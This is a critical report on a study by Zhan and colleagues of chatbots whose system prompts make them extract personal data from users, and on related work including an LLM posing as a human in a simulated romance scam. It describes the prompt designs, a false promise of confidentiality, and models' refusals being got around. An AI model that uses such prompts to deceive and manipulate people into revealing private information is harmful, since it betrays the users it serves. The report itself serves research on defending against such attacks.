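# Malicious chatbots that get users to reveal personal data: the study by Zhan et al.

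## The threat and how the chatbots were built

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to users' messages. People often reveal facts about themselves when they ask these chatbots about work, health and family. Most research on the privacy of such conversations concerns ordinary chatbots, which are not designed to seek personal information. In this report, a malicious chatbot is one whose operator has instructed the LLM to collect the user's personal information.

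Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built several chatbots of this kind and tested them on 502 people in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants to conditions by chance. They presented the study, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, in Seattle in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security. The authors are Xiao Zhan and William Seymour of King's College London, Juan Carlos Carrillo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Jose Such, who works at both.

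### System prompts and custom chatbots

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. It is ordinary text, so writing one takes no programming. A shop might use one to make the model answer only questions about deliveries. With different system prompts, the same model can serve as a language tutor or as an interviewer with an undisclosed purpose. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, and it requires data, computing power and access to the model itself. Zhan and colleagues chose system prompts because they require fewer resources and because most builders of malicious LLM applications already use them.

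OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let users write the system prompt, or instructions, for their own version of ChatGPT and publish this "custom GPT" for strangers to use. Zhan and colleagues put the size of OpenAI's store at more than 3 million chatbots. That number comes from the store's launch in January 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* gave it as the count of all custom GPTs that users had created in the two months since the feature was announced, not the number available in the store.

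OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, and the standard retirement date for existing ones is 11 December 2026, with extensions into February 2027 for some organisations. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* confirms that the change affects every ChatGPT plan, though the timetable varies. Google will replace Gems, its equivalent, from March 2027 at the earliest, according to Comms With AI's trade guide *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*. The guide's author checked the vendors' pages on 4 December 2026 and found no similar retirement in Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude.

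Third parties will still be able to get written instructions to ChatGPT users through plugins, OpenAI's replacement. Plugins can include "skills", which are also instructions for the model, and some plugins contain only skills, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* says developers must submit a plugin for review before the public can use it. It is unclear whether that review would catch a prompt like the ones in the study, and Zhan and colleagues had called for stricter audits of chatbot stores. An attacker also doesn't need a store. For the trial, the researchers put their chatbots on their own web page and ran the models on university machines, and anyone with modest means could do the same.

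### What people tell ordinary chatbots

People volunteer a good deal of personal data even to chatbots that, unlike malicious ones, have no instruction to ask for it. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues found medical records and payslips in a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The most recent large survey, *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, covers conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that users had made public through a share link. The researchers used a language model to search only what the users had typed. Of 100,342 conversations, 8,131 (about 8%) contained private data. Location accounted for 39% of the items found, and profile details such as names, jobs and family for another 25%. Health and financial data made up about 4% each. The researchers rated roughly three quarters of the items as low risk and 23% as high or critical, a group that includes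 passwords and health records of identifiable people.

Mollaeefar and colleagues regard the 8% as a lower bound, since people had judged these conversations fit to share and presumably kept more private ones to themselves. The true figure does seem likely to be higher. Their scheme also has no separate categories for religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, which would lower the count further. The figure is still rough, because their detection method was accurate 77.5% of the time when checked against expert annotators.

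Mollaeefar and colleagues also looked at when people disclose personal information. In conversations of more than 15,000 characters, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. They suggest that users may gradually lose sight of privacy as a conversation deepens. Other, more ordinary explanations are possible. For example, someone who spends an hour on a job application may add their name and address at the end because that is when the letter needs them. But if the first explanation is even partly right, an operator who wants personal information has a reason to keep people talking.

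### The threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they control and what they stand to gain. In this study, the attacker is whoever writes the system prompt. They choose the model and its instructions, and don't need to alter the model, break into any computer or know who the user is. The user sees a normal chat window and comes with their own request. Users can refuse to answer, lie or leave at any time, so the attack consists entirely of asking questions that people are willing to answer.

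The attacker collects personal information from many people at once without taking part in any of the conversations, whereas a human running an ordinary confidence trick has to spend time on each victim. The attack also targets the chatbot's own users, unlike the malicious LLM applications that researchers had studied before, which write phishing emails or harmful code for use against other people.

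Zhan and colleagues stress that the attack takes little skill. The university's press release, *Beware of IA chatbots!* (UPV, 2025), lists hackers and authoritarian states among the possible attackers, but also people with bad intentions and hardly any technical knowledge. "You don't need to know how to program or be a hacker," says Such.

An attacker who runs the chatbot on their own server can collect users' answers simply by reading the logs. Collecting them through a chatbot in a commercial store takes another step. OpenAI does not let the builder of a custom GPT read users' conversations, but a custom GPT can connect to an outside service, which may receive relevant parts of what the user types. ChatGPT may ask the user for approval first, depending on the set-up, but OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with the data. Zhan and colleagues identify such connections as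 a way to get personal information out of a store chatbot. They did not try it because they kept all their chatbots in-house.

The threat model assumes the user is already talking to the chatbot. The trial could not address how an attacker would attract people to an unknown chatbot, because the researchers recruited participants and paid them to chat.

### An earlier chatbot with a hidden task

Zhan and colleagues write that they investigate "for the first time" how someone can deliberately design chatbots to extract personal information. This claim is too broad. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in October 2023, had already explored chatbots that try to obtain personal information through harmless-looking questions. That paper mainly studied inference. A language model can often work out where someone lives, or how much they earn, from text that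 doesn't state it. A chatbot can also steer the user towards writing text that makes such inferences possible.

The formal set-up in *Beyond Memorization* closely resembles the threat model of Zhan et al. The user can only exchange messages with the model, and only the adversary has access to the system prompt. The model's hidden task is to find out private attributes of the user, and in each round it steers the conversation to refine its inferences. Staab and colleagues ran this chatbot in a simulated experiment and concluded that the models of the time could already carry out this task.

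A simulation of this sort can show that a model is able to do the task. It is much weaker evidence about people, who may find the questions odd, give a false name or stop answering. Zhan and colleagues cite the earlier paper for its results on inference and do not treat its chatbot as a forerunner. Their claim to be first holds if read narrowly, since the trial with human participants was new in 2025 but the idea of a chatbot that secretly collects personal data was not. Staab and colleagues also studied what a model could infer, whereas Zhan and colleagues counted what people disclosed.

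### Two theories of disclosure

Zhan and colleagues took their designs from two lines of research on why people reveal things about themselves.

One line of research treats disclosure as a trade in which people give up some privacy when they expect enough in return, such as convenience or a better recommendation. Researchers call this the privacy-utility trade-off, and they have used it to explain why people who say they worry about privacy so often share their data anyway. If the theory applies to chatbots, users should be more willing to share personal data with a chatbot that has just helped them.

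The other line starts from the fact that disclosure is social. People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and they tell a sympathetic listener more than an indifferent one. Studies of online forums and pre-LLM dialogue systems had linked this kind of reciprocity to self-disclosure. An attacker can exploit it by making a request for data look like part of a friendly exchange, so that the user never stops to weigh the risk. A chatbot has no life of its own to confide, so the researchers had the model tell short stories about other people's experiences.

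### The four chatbots

The trial compared four designs, each defined by its system prompt. Suppose a user writes, "I started a new job last month and I've been sleeping badly. Any tips?" This message and the replies below are invented examples, not quotes from the trial.

The **benign chatbot** is the control condition. It uses the model's default system prompt, which sets it up as a conversational assistant and contains no instruction to collect data. It might reply: "Try to keep the same bedtime every night, and avoid coffee after lunch. If work is on your mind, write down tomorrow's tasks before you go to bed."

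The **direct chatbot** is instructed to ask openly for personal information in every interaction. Its prompt includes no strategy for making people want to answer and no guidance about helping the user first. A typical reply could be, "How old are you, and which city do you live in? What is your new job?"

In each turn, the **user-benefit chatbot** first deals with the request and then asks for personal information. The user would get the advice about bedtime and coffee, followed by "What do you do for a living, and how old are you?" The questions are much the same as the direct chatbot's, but the user has received something before being asked, as the theory of the trade requires.

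The **reciprocal chatbot** keeps both of these steps and adds a social one. Its instructions are to show empathy, offer emotional support, share relatable stories, and acknowledge the user's feelings without judging them. It also assures the user of confidentiality. It might write: "That sounds exhausting, and the first weeks in a job are hard for a lot of people. One woman in your position slept better once she stopped reading work messages after dinner. What is it about the job that keeps you awake? Is there someone at home you can talk to about it?" The last question is a way of asking who the user lives with, though it reads as concern.

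The reciprocal design includes everything in the user-benefit design, so the trial compares help followed by a question with help, warmth and a question. It does not test the two theories separately. The reciprocal design also adds stories, sympathy and a promise of confidentiality together, so if its chatbot does better or worse than the user-benefit one, the comparison cannot show which of the three made the difference. The promise of confidentiality is not really reciprocity, and a real attacker who made it would be lying.

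### The models behind them

Zhan and colleagues ran each of the four system prompts on three models, making twelve chatbots. The models were Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, both from Meta. The numbers before the "B" give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The two smaller models each take up less than 20 gigabytes, so an attacker could run either one without a server, while Llama 3 70B needs about 130. All three models refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal data, but the researchers easily got around this. They tested the prompts internally and revised them after pilot rounds with people who did not take part in the main trial.

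Participants might reveal sensitive facts, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not want to send these to an outside company. They therefore needed models they could run on the university's own computers, which ruled out commercial ones such as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model.

To find out whether this mattered, the researchers ran a comparison without participants. They gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the same system prompts as the candidate models, and synthetic user messages about business, medical and everyday matters. Earlier work had shown that people disclose personal information in situations like these. The researchers measured how similar the replies were in meaning, fit to the context and emotional tone. The Mistral and Llama models' replies were close to GPT-4o's. A fourth candidate, Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters, often strayed from its instructions,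 and the researchers dropped it.

The comparison suggests only that GPT-4o, given these prompts, wrote much the same sort of thing as the models in the trial. No one answered GPT-4o's questions, so how much people would have told it is a guess, though a reasonable one. Zhan and colleagues leave it to future research to confirm that their findings apply to commercial models. All of these models are also old, and a commercial model of late 2026 might refuse such a system prompt more firmly or follow it far more skilfully. A test on GPT-4o from 2024 cannot show which.

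### The hypotheses

Zhan and colleagues set out four predictions before presenting their results. Here, "significantly" has its statistical meaning, by a margin too large to easily attribute to chance.

1. Malicious chatbots collect significantly more personal information than benign ones.
2. The user-benefit chatbot collects the most. The researchers thus expected the trade of privacy for help to yield more data than the social approach.
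3. Users perceive the reciprocal chatbot as the least risky for their privacy and the most trustworthy. This prediction concerns how people judge the chatbot, and makes no claim about how much they tell it.
4. Malicious chatbots that run on a large model collect significantly more than those on a small one, with no effect on perceived privacy risk or trustworthiness.

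## How much people disclosed

Three of the four predictions concern how much personal information people reveal. To test them, Zhan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to one of the twelve chatbots. Nobody talked to more than one, because suspicion from a first conversation could have carried over into a second.

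### The trial

Participants had to have completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more, speak English well, and have used an LLM chatbot before. The researchers paid each of them $4 for about 20 minutes. Their average age was 37, and most lived in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or in the United States.

Zhan and colleagues first told participants only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. They withheld the real purpose because people who knew it would have been more careful about what they said. After the chat and a questionnaire, the researchers explained the purpose, and anyone who objected could withdraw and have their data removed, without penalty. The university's ethics board had approved this procedure.

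The chat page offered some example openings, but participants could talk about anything. This made the conversations more natural but more uneven, since someone who wants advice about a divorce has more to reveal than someone who wants a film recommendation. Random assignment should spread such differences fairly evenly across the groups. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in general concern about privacy, attitudes to security or inclination to return favours.

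Zhan and colleagues excluded 98 of the 600 people. Sixty had failed an attention check, 30 had not interacted enough with their chatbot, and 8 had given the same answer to every item on the questionnaire. That left 502, with 40 to 45 per chatbot. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed at least 39 per chatbot for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Excluding the 30 participants who hardly interacted could bias the result. If some of them left because the chatbot's questions put them off, the exclusion removed people who had resisted the attack. The bias is probably small, since the twelve groups ended up almost equal in size.

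The fact that participants were paid may matter more. People on Prolific earn money by answering researchers' questions, and they may answer a chatbot's questions just as readily. This would raise the counts for the malicious chatbots more than for the benign one, which seldom asks anything personal. But someone with an urgent problem might tell a chatbot more than a paid participant would. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger.

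### Counting data points

The researchers used NuExtract, an LLM trained to pull specified facts out of free text, to search each conversation for 103 categories of personal information. The categories range from names and ages to credit card numbers. The researchers drew them from privacy laws, American government guidelines and research on which data people consider sensitive. They measured disclosure by counting the items found, or data points, in each conversation.

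To check NuExtract, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, five from each chatbot, and compared the results using Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two coders agree on 90% of their decisions and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. NuExtract and the human coder reached 0.818, which is high by the usual conventions. Presidio, an older Microsoft tool that the researchers also tried, scored only 0.32.

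A kappa of 0.818 leaves room for error, but Zhan and colleagues regard it as sufficient, mainly because they wanted to compare groups rather than establish an absolute number. That comparison depends on NuExtract making the same kinds of mistakes in every group, which an overall kappa doesn't measure. For example, NuExtract might extract "34, Leeds, nurse" more accurately than the facts in a long story about a family quarrel, and some chatbots may have prompted more stories than others.

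The count also weights all data points equally, so a person who gives their age, country and favourite sport scores three times as high as one who reveals only that they have HIV. False answers, such as a made-up name, count as disclosures too, which matters because some participants lied, and they lied more to some chatbots than to others.

Zhan and colleagues did not publish the conversations. Participants had consented to the release of anonymised versions, but the researchers found they could not reliably anonymise the conversations. Even without names, the dates and stages of a career can be enough to identify someone. Withholding the conversations seems right, but it means outsiders can't repeat the count or try one that gives more weight to sensitive facts.

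### Malicious against benign

As the first prediction stated, participants disclosed significantly more to each of the three malicious designs than to the benign chatbot. Most conversations with the benign chatbot contained close to zero data points, with a few outliers. This is unsurprising, since the chatbot rarely or never asked for personal data in 84.9% of these conversations. Most of these participants volunteered little in a short conversation on a topic of their choice, although Mollaeefar and colleagues found that people can volunteer a lot to ordinary chatbots.

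Zhan and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the conversations by number of data points and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. The test suits skewed data like these, with many values near zero, but it shows only that one group tends to disclose more than another, not how much more. They present the counts as a box plot and do not report averages.

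King's College London stated in its press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The release does not explain where the number comes from, and Zhan and colleagues do not give it in the preprint of their paper. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) also present the main results without it in the slides for their Seattle talk, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. UPV wrote only of "significantly more" information in its own press release, as did the researchers' group, HASP Lab, in its blog post *Malicious LLMs deceive people*.

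The figure of 12.5 is probably the average for the most productive malicious chatbot divided by the average for a benign one. If so, it may be correct but not mean much, because dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable result. As an invented example, suppose the malicious chatbot averages 10 data points per conversation. If the benign one averages 0.8, the ratio is 12.5, but it would be 25 at an average of 0.4 and about 6 at 1.6. With about 40 people per chatbot, two or three talkative participants in the benign group could make that much difference, as could a few mistakes by NuExtract. The words "up to" also suggest that 12.5 is the largest of several ratios, and the largest is the most likely to be partly due to chance.

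The finding that malicious chatbots obtain much more personal data does not depend on the 12.5 figure. But that figure is not a usable estimate of how much more a real malicious chatbot would collect, at least until someone publishes the calculation.

### Asking openly worked best

The user-benefit and direct chatbots collected about the same amount of personal data, with no significant difference between them, and both collected significantly more than the third malicious chatbot, the empathetic reciprocal one. This contradicted Zhan and colleagues' second prediction, that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most. When the researchers call the reciprocal chatbot the "most effective", they are also considering how people perceived it and how truthfully they answered.

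Helping first made no difference, partly because the direct chatbot often did so too, even though its system prompt did not tell it to. In 54.1% of its conversations, it dealt with the user's request before asking for personal information. LLM developers train their models to be helpful, and telling a model to ask questions does not remove that tendency.

The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory that people trade privacy for usefulness. A better test would include a chatbot that gives no help, though its users might leave. The trial could also have missed a small difference between the two designs, since the researchers designed it to detect medium-sized effects.

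It is less clear why the reciprocal chatbot collected fewer data points than the other two. According to the researchers' coding of the conversations, all three malicious designs asked for personal data about equally often. But the coding sorted whole conversations into broad levels, so it could miss a difference in the number of questions per message. A chatbot that devotes most of its reply to sympathy and a story may have room for only one question, while a blunter one asks for age, city and job at once. Its questions may also invite longer answers that contain fewer separate facts. Zhan and colleagues do not test either explanation.

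A later experiment, reported in *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), had somewhat different results. Its 84 Chinese participants talked to chatbots that all had instructions to obtain personal information and hide that aim. Some of these chatbots also used a persuasion strategy, such as making a wrong guess about the user so that the user would correct it. When the chatbots were not seeking any particular kind of information, those with a strategy obtained an average of 2.26 items per conversation, compared with 1.73 for those without one.

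Strategies helped in the later experiment, whereas in the trial by Zhan and colleagues the plainest design did as well as any. The two findings are compatible because the baselines differ. The direct chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial asked openly, while the plain chatbot in the later experiment had to disguise its questions. A strategy may help an attacker more when the questions can't be obvious. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Zhang and colleagues divided their 84 people among 14 combinations of strategy and goal, which leaves about six people in each, even if every person had nine conversations.

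### What people revealed

Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. This order was much the same for every chatbot design. They disclosed sensitive facts, such as health conditions and income, less often. Some participants also revealed information about friends and relatives who had not agreed to take part in the study.

This is less sensitive than the phrase "personal information" may suggest, since many people put their job title and country on a public profile. But these details are more revealing in combination, and an attacker who knows someone's age, employer and hobbies can write that person a more convincing fraudulent message.

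Zhan and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortage of sensitive data. People may have been cautious, or the chatbots may not have asked. The prompts told the chatbots to seek personal information in general, so they could comply by asking about age and hobbies. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the shortage. None of their conversations yielded authenticating information, the kind that proves who someone is, when the chatbots had no particular target, but 43.7% did when the chatbots were instructed to seek it. Health information appeared in about 20% of the untargeted conversations and 55% of those that targeted it. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, and people may well invent an ID number. Still, the low counts for sensitive data in the 2025 trial are not good evidence that people would refuse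 to give it.

### Differences between the models

The fourth prediction was that a large model would collect more data than a small one. Llama 3 70B did collect significantly more data points than either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and the two small models did not differ significantly from each other.

Mistral's count was low because its malicious versions typically asked for personal data in the first two or three rounds and then stopped following the system prompt. Once a participant replied with a question, the chatbot answered it and stopped trying to collect data. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how willing people were to talk to Mistral.

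Comparing the two Llama models is more informative because they come from the same developer and asked for data in a similar share of their conversations. The larger one, Llama 3 70B, tended to ask several questions in a row. One participant, who had just mentioned looking for work and liking video games, got three questions back and complained that "most people just ask one question at a time". Participants were significantly more likely to rate Llama 3 70B than the smaller models as asking for too much personal data, but they did not see it as riskier or less trustworthy.

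Llama 3 70B was also more engaging to talk to than Llama 3 8B. When a participant claimed to enjoy dancing with squirrels, Llama 3 70B gave some facts about squirrel species and then asked whether the participant had family or roommates to share this "squirrel-filled life" with. When a participant told Llama 3 8B about the beaches near their home, it made a polite remark and asked what they did for a living.

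The larger model's advantage could therefore come from asking more questions, from holding a better conversation, or both. The evidence that size matters is also weak, because it rests on one pair of models and the difference between them only just reached significance (p = 0.04, where 0.05 is the usual threshold). The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't add much. They found no significant difference between GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but those models only chose and refined the strategy, while GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw.

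The small models collected far more personal data from people with a malicious prompt than with the benign one, so they were good enough for an attacker.

### Comparison with a form

Websites have long collected personal data through forms, so Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot collects it more effectively. They recruited 50 new people and told them that they could provide some information before the chat for a more personalised experience, or continue without providing any. Those who agreed saw 14 fields, including age, city, income and religion, and an open question about anything else. No chat followed, and the researchers then explained why.

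Twelve of the 50 (24%) gave some information, compared with 97.5% of the people who talked to the user-benefit chatbot on Llama 3 70B and 93% of those who talked to the reciprocal chatbot on the same model. Only three people completed the whole form, and all three gave details that contradicted their Prolific records.

The gap is very large, but the comparison favours the chatbots in several ways. Zhan and colleagues chose these two from nine malicious chatbots because they had been the "most successful" at obtaining personal information. They do not define success here, and it is odd that they left out the direct design, which collected more data points overall than the reciprocal one. In the main part of the paper, they still describe the results as those of malicious chatbots in general. The form group was also recruited separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to a form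 or a chatbot.

Zhan and colleagues compare two different measures: the 6% of people who filled in every field, and the 84% and 88% of questions that participants answered when the two chatbots asked for personal information. Someone who answered nine questions out of ten would count as a failure by the first measure and as 90% by the second. The published numbers show that 38 people gave nothing and three gave everything, so the share of all fields filled in must lie between 6% and 24%, still far below 84%.

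A harder problem is that the form described the information as entirely optional and had a button for skipping it, and nothing suggests that the chatbots did the same. The chat was also the task people had come to do, while the form was a step before it. The gap in disclosure might have been considerably smaller if the form had had no skip button, or if the chatbots had begun by telling users they didn't have to answer.

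The difference in depth is harder to attribute to the button. The form's open question got three answers, one of which was "I like country music". About nine in ten participants in the two chatbot groups revealed something the form had no field for, such as a health problem or details about their family. One participant asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice. When it asked how the couple had met, the participant replied that they had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

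## Why the empathetic chatbot aroused less suspicion

The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer data points than the other two malicious designs, so the argument that it is the most dangerous depends on how people reacted to it. After the chat, participants used five-point scales to rate how risky the chatbot seemed for their privacy, how much they trusted it, whether it had asked for too much, and whether its questions were relevant and justified. They also reported whether they had given it false or incomplete information.

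### The ratings

Participants reacted similarly to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. They perceived a significantly higher privacy risk than people who had talked to the benign or reciprocal chatbot, and were more likely to think that the chatbot had asked for too much personal data. They also found its questions less relevant and less justified, and more of them said they had given false or incomplete answers.

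Participants responded to the reciprocal chatbot almost as favorably as to the benign one. Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in trust, in the relevance and justification of the questions, or in how often people reported giving false data. On perceived privacy risk, they say only that the reciprocal chatbot scored lowest of the three malicious designs. As with the counts of data points, the trial could have missed a small difference.

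The researchers predicted that people would find the reciprocal chatbot the least risky and the most trustworthy, and they consider this confirmed. The evidence is stronger for risk than for trust. People trusted the direct chatbot significantly less than the reciprocal one, but the only significant difference in trust the researchers report for the user-benefit chatbot is between it and the benign one.

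Participants revealed the most to the two chatbots they thought asked for too much, so suspicion did not stop them from answering. Zhan and colleagues compare this to the privacy paradox, the gap between people's privacy worries and their behaviour. But participants rated the chatbots only after the chat, so some may have become suspicious late in the conversation, when they had already answered most of the questions.

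### What people objected to

The researchers also coded the conversations and participants' written feedback. They found discomfort with the chatbot's questions in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. The direct chatbot asked where people lived, then pressed them for the specific city or area. One participant described feeling "like I was being interrogated".

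Many complaints were about relevance and timing. One person told a user-benefit chatbot that they were thinking of changing jobs because of poor pay and awkwardness around their colleagues. The chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues, and then for the person's name and age. The participant had expected questions about their skills, and had to repeat the original request to get advice. Another participant had already mentioned names, addresses and occupations while discussing their siblings, but found a sudden request for contact information odd. An address is hardly less sensitive than an email address, but the addresses had come up as part of the story.

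The reciprocal chatbot tended to ask about whatever the participant had just said. Participants described these conversations as natural and supportive, and one compared them to messaging a friend. Another noticed the personal questions but "didn't really mind", because the chatbot was polite and the questions did not seem too sensitive.

A small minority of participants found the stories about other people's experiences "inauthentic" and "unnecessary". One objected to a request for information, telling the chatbot, "You don't need it. You're just an AI". This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues' statement that no participant reported any discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot. They suggest that a more sophisticated version could drop the stories for users who dislike them and rely on the supportive tone, which drew no complaints.

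Empathy probably explains part of the difference in ratings, but the comments suggest that relevant questions mattered at least as much. If the reciprocal chatbot collected less data because it put fewer questions in each message, people may have been less suspicious simply because it asked for less. Its promise of confidentiality could also have made sharing data seem less risky.

### Who gave false answers

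Some participants told the chatbot they were making things up. One gave the name "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and others asked it to call them Knight or Anonymous. More often, people were vague, giving an age range or saying only that they came from a small city. The researchers saw openly fictitious answers with the direct and user-benefit chatbots, but never with the reciprocal or benign ones.

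The questionnaire asked everyone whether they had given the chatbot false data, but a person who lies to a chatbot might also lie in a questionnaire. Zhan and colleagues therefore randomly selected 70 people who said they had given false data and 70 who said they had given real data. They compared these people's answers to the chatbot with their Prolific records, which cover age, gender, country, ethnicity, and whether someone works or studies. They also counted obvious pseudonyms as false. Only 61 of the 140 had disclosed something the researchers could check.

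| What participants reported | Sampled | Checked | Report confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave false data | 70 | 41 | 40 |
| Gave real data | 70 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 140 | 61 | 57 |

The researchers conclude that 93% of the people they could check had reported honestly. Most of these had admitted giving false data, and there is little reason to doubt such an admission. The second row matters more here, because the claim that the reciprocal chatbot obtained truthful answers depends on believing people who say they told the truth. Of the 20 people in that row, 17 had reported honestly, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The check also covers only basic demographic facts, so it cannot show whether someone's account of an illness or a marriage was true.

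Of the 40 people whose false answers the researchers confirmed, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit one, 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the benign one. These counts do not show what share of each chatbot's users lied, because the researchers do not report how many users of each chatbot gave answers that could be checked. That number was probably small for the benign chatbot, since few people told it anything about themselves.

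The 17 to 4 split is still useful evidence. The four designs had similar numbers of participants, and age and country were among the most common disclosures to all three malicious chatbots, so a difference in what the researchers could check is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People very probably did lie more to the direct and user-benefit chatbots, as participants' own reports also indicate.

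### What "most effective" means

The reciprocal chatbot collected the least personal information of the three malicious chatbots. Yet in their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". One of their conference slides describes the reciprocal chatbot as the most effective of the malicious ones, and King's College London repeated the claim in its press release. A reader would naturally take this to mean that it collected the most information. The paper's introduction also describes reciprocity as most effective "in collecting more personal data", which is true only in comparison with the benign chatbot.

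Zhan and colleagues describe the result more accurately in their discussion of limitations, where they write that reciprocal chatbots elicit "less but more truthful data". Whether that is better for an attacker depends partly on how many true facts are left once the false ones are removed:

true facts = data points × (1 − share that are false)

As an invented example, suppose the direct chatbot collects 10 data points per conversation and the reciprocal one collects 7, of which 10% are false. The reciprocal chatbot then collects 6.3 true data points. The direct chatbot collects 6 if 40% of its data points are false, but 8 if only 20% are. The reciprocal chatbot collects more true data points only if more than 37% of the direct chatbot's are false.

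The paper does not report how many true facts users gave each design, so it is unclear which of these cases is closer to the truth. A share as high as 37% seems doubtful, though, because someone who gives a false name may give their real age, job and hobbies in the same conversation and still count as a person who gave false data.

An attacker might care about more than collecting true facts. An attacker who can't tell false answers from true ones may prefer a shorter, more reliable list. Users who feel comfortable may also come back, and are less likely to report the chatbot. These are reasonable grounds for calling the reciprocal chatbot the most dangerous, but the trial did not measure whether people would return or complain. Its results support the narrower claim that the reciprocal chatbot had the best combination of disclosure and low suspicion.

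### Whether people noticed

Public accounts of the study go further and suggest that people gave away information without noticing. King's College London wrote that users had "minimal awareness of the privacy risks". In UPV's press release, Such says that users notice the strange questions with some strategies but "do not realise this" when the chatbot exploits the social side of conversation. HASP Lab's blog post, written with ChatGPT's help, says that many participants "didn't realize" the chatbot was steering them towards personal topics.

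The claim that the empathetic chatbot aroused less suspicion is an inference from the low ratings for risk and the friendly comments. The published account of the trial reports no question about whether participants thought the chatbot was trying to get something from them, and the slides do not list this among the topics the questionnaire covered.

The inference is plausible for many participants, but someone can notice a chatbot's requests for personal information and still see little risk in answering. The participant who "didn't really mind" the reciprocal chatbot's questions had plainly noticed them, as had the one who told the chatbot it was just an AI. The researchers could have tested awareness directly by asking participants, before revealing the study's purpose, what they thought the chatbot was designed to do.

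### Trust in the researchers

Participants may have trusted the chatbots because they trusted the people running the study. Before the chat, they had read an information sheet, agreed to a consent form and entered their Prolific ID. Someone who finds an unknown chatbot on the internet doesn't have these reasons to trust it.

Zhan and colleagues accept that this could have had some influence but give three reasons it does not invalidate their results. Participants did not know the full purpose of the study until the end. Their ratings and false answers differed significantly between chatbots, although the same researchers ran them all. And many participants lied to the chatbot about details that Prolific already held and the researchers could see, which would make little sense if they saw the chatbot as just another way of talking to the researchers.

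These replies are convincing about the comparison between chatbots, because trust in the university should have been about the same in every group. They are less convincing about how much people disclosed overall, since everyone might have told a stranger's chatbot less. The third reply also rests mainly on people who used the direct or user-benefit chatbot. People who used the reciprocal one seldom gave false details, perhaps partly because they trusted the researchers.

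In the questionnaire, participants, including those who had talked to malicious chatbots, said they would be about as willing to share the same information with a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT. This indirectly suggests that the university setting was not essential, but participants were only saying what they would do, and ChatGPT is itself a familiar name.

### A week instead of one session

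Each participant had a single conversation, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change over time. Users could grow more suspicious as the questions continue, or friendliness could turn into attachment.

An experiment on romance scams offers some evidence about the second possibility. In these scams, criminals befriend people online for weeks before persuading them to put money into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) simulated the friendship stage over seven days. Participants texted on WhatsApp with two partners and believed that both were human. One was a trained member of university staff. The other was an LLM set up to text like a person, with typing errors, delays and an invented life story, and told to deny being an AI. All conversations stayed platonic.

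At the end of the week, the 22 people who completed the experiment reported significantly more trust in the LLM than in the human partner. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and not significant for reliability. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the LLM, compared with 18% for the human. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which may have affected the result.

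Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked the LLM whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its story about typing between work projects. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked out which. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight. That may be right, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so people had evidently noticed some difference between the partners. They didn't treat it as a reason for distrust, which is another reason not to take a low risk rating as proof that people noticed nothing.

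Gressel and colleagues' experiment shows that an LLM can keep up a warm conversation for a week and then get people to do what it asks. It is only partial evidence about the reciprocal chatbot, because it measured trust and compliance rather than how much personal information people disclosed. Its participants also thought they were confiding in a person, whereas Zhan and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The sample was small, and the researchers had asked people to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the LLM didn't have to persuade anyone to start talking.

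### A chatbot that adapts to the user

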